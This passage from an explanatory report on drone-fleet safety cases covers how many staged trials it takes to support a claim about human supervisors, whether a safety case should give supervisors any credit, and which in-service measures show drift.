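A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The company would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1%. It should count the failure even if it has since retrained the supervisor or changed the screen. If the change is large enough to make the earlier trials irrelevant, the company has to discard the earlier successes along with the failure.

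Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the hazard occurs and how much harm it could do. If dangerous winds occurred ten times a year and nothing else protected the drones, that rate would mean one failure every ten years on average. If they occurred every day, it would mean three or four a year.

Waiting for 300 real events is usually impractical and sometimes unethical. If a serious front crosses the suburb once a month, collecting them would take 25 years, and every failure could hurt someone. The company therefore has to stage events, for example by adding simulated drones to the supervisor's normal display and putting them in a simulated storm. The three levels of testing in HIFuzz are one way to decide which events are safe to stage.

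With ten supervisors, five shifts a week each and one staged event per shift, 300 trials would take six weeks. But supervisors would soon learn to expect one event per shift and relax after it. Staging no event on some shifts and two on others would make events harder to predict, but emergencies would still be more common than in real life. Supervisors would therefore probably respond somewhat better in the trials than in a real emergency.

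The trials also have to include different people and conditions. Testing one supervisor 300 times shows very little about a colleague who works nights, and 300 successes with a single affected drone don't show whether supervisors can handle a storm. If the safety case relies on supervisors in storms, the company needs 300 successful storm trials to support the same 1% claim.

### Giving the supervisor no credit

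A company can avoid much of this testing if its drones are safe without the supervisor. For each hazard, it can ask whether the drone would still be safe if nobody acted, which treats the supervisor as a safety measure that has failed. Clothier and colleagues describe a related quality, fail safety, which is the chance that a failed safety measure can still reach a state that limits the harm.

| Hazard | What happens if nobody acts | Does the case rely on the supervisor? |
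|---|---|---|
| The radio link drops | The drone returns to base | No, if the route home is safe |
| The battery runs low | The drone lands at the nearest prepared pad | No, if it starts early enough |
| A drone disappears on a shared route | The next drone leaves as planned | Yes, unless the software holds it |
| The wind ahead is too strong | The drone flies into it | Yes, unless it detects the wind and lands |

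If the answer is no, the company can keep the supervisor as an extra precaution without proving how quickly that person reacts. If the answer is yes, it needs evidence for all six claims, or it has to change the drone or the operation.

There is a good case for this test. Because radio links fail, the company already has to make the drone reasonably safe without human help, at least for a while. The supervisor's performance is also hard to measure and changes with fatigue, fleet size and the number of false alarms. Without the test, designers can too easily write "the supervisor will intervene" instead of fixing a gap in the software.

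The case against the test is that people sometimes catch problems that designers did not foresee. Because the test covers only known hazards, it gives supervisors no credit for catching others. It would have given none to the supervisor who took control of the Notre Dame drone as it neared the ground, though that intervention may have saved the aircraft. A company that passed the test for every hazard it knew about might also decide that it didn't need supervisors.

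People miss some unforeseen problems, as the climb to 734 feet and the tilted cameras after Hurricane Ian showed. Such problems are also the hardest to stage in a trial, because somebody has to think of an event before staging it. So it is reasonable to believe that supervisors add some protection against surprises, but hard to justify a figure for how much.

The test is most useful for finding where a safety case relies on the supervisor, and is a poor way to decide whether to have a supervisor at all. For known hazards, a company should rely on a supervisor only as far as its trial results justify. It can still keep supervisors for hazards it did not foresee, and give them the training and authority to stop a flight that looks wrong, without using them to lower the calculated risk.

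Some missions would fail the test and still be worth flying. A rescue team searching open water for someone who is drowning might accept a drone that needs constant attention, because few other people are at risk and waiting could be fatal. The team should then say openly that it relies on the supervisor, and perhaps assign one person to each drone.

Even if a safety case gives the supervisor no credit for preventing accidents, the supervisor can still cause one. A drone that is safe if nobody acts may be unsafe if the supervisor selects the wrong mode or sends it into another drone's path, as the simulated drone that climbed to 377 metres after a change of mode suggests. The company therefore has to check whether the drone stays safe after a plausible wrong command, as well as when nobody acts.

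### What to monitor in service

The conditions under which a company tested its supervisors will change. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that a safety case built on evidence from the design stage can become invalid as its assumptions change during operation. Denney and Pai, in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, say that a safety case should come with a plan for keeping it consistent with the system as people actually operate it.

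A series of small, sensible changes can be harder to spot than a single large change. Denney and Pai (2024) call this practical drift in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Staff relax a precaution to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Each uneventful week seems to confirm that the operation is safe, although its safety margin is shrinking.

In one example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera and is supposed to stop using the camera system if it becomes unreliable. In an invented set of tests, this works 24 times out of 32 (75%). The operator then sets a limit of two failures in ten runs. Later, to free the runway sooner, the operator lets the aircraft go further off course before switching the camera system off, and records four failures in ten runs.

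Combining both sets of results gives 30 successes out of 42, or 71%. The estimated risk of leaving the side of the runway rises by about half but stays in the same official category, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk rises to about 15 times its original level, which exceeds the approved limit even if no aircraft has left the runway.

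The operator notices the first change only because it keeps counting failures by the original definition. It should track supervisors' response times the same way. If the safety case requires a response within 20 seconds and the operator later allows 40, it should still record every response over 20 seconds as late.

For the fleet of 20 delivery drones, the company might monitor the following. The thresholds are only examples, and a real company would have to derive them from its own safety case.

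| What to record | Threshold for a review | What it would call into question |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wind without an alert | Any case | The supervisor is told |
| Staged alerts that the supervisor misses | 4 in 100 | The supervisor notices |
| Wrong predictions of what a drone will do | 5 in 100 | The supervisor understands |
| The slowest 5% of responses | Over 20 seconds | There is enough time |
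| Commands that a drone does not confirm | 1 in 1,000 | The command works |
| Interventions that leave a drone worse off | Any case | The supervisor does not make matters worse |
| Drones in the air per supervisor | More than 20 | The conditions of every trial |

Counting misses is a slow way to detect a decline. If supervisors' true miss rate is 1%, they will reach the threshold of four misses in 100 staged alerts only about 2% of the time, so there will be few needless reviews. But if their miss rate triples to 3%, they will reach the threshold only about 35% of the time in any 100 alerts. Response times may reveal the problem sooner because every alert provides a measurement, even when the supervisor handles it successfully.

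The company should review its safety case whenever a result crosses a threshold, but some changes should trigger a review before any results come in. These include a larger fleet, a new screen, a software update that changes a fallback, longer shifts, extra duties for the supervisor, and flights over a new area. An accident at another company should also prompt a review if the same thing could happen in its own operation. After Tolleson, for example, any delivery company could have checked what its software does when a drone disappears.

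The company should also review successful rescues. If a supervisor saves a drone from a hazard that is missing from the safety case, that is evidence that the supervisor is useful and that the hazard analysis is incomplete. The company should add the hazard, find out whether the drone would have been safe without help, and stage similar events for other supervisors, who may react more slowly.

A review can take weeks, and the drones may be flying in the meantime, so the company needs to decide in advance which flights to stop and how far to cut the fleet. For instance, if supervisors start responding too slowly with 20 drones, the company could go back to the largest number at which they passed the original trials until they pass new trials with more drones.
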